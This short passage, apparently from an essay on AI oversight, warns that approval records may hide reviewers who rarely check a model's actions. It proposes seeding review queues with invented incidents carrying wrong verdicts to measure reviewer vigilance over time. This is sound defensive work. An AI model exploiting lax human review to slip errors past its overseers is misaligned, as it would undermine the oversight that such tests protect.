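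An organisation may record that a person approved every action even when hardly anyone was checking. It could test for this by occasionally adding invented incidents with wrong verdicts to the review queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers become less careful as they come to trust the model.
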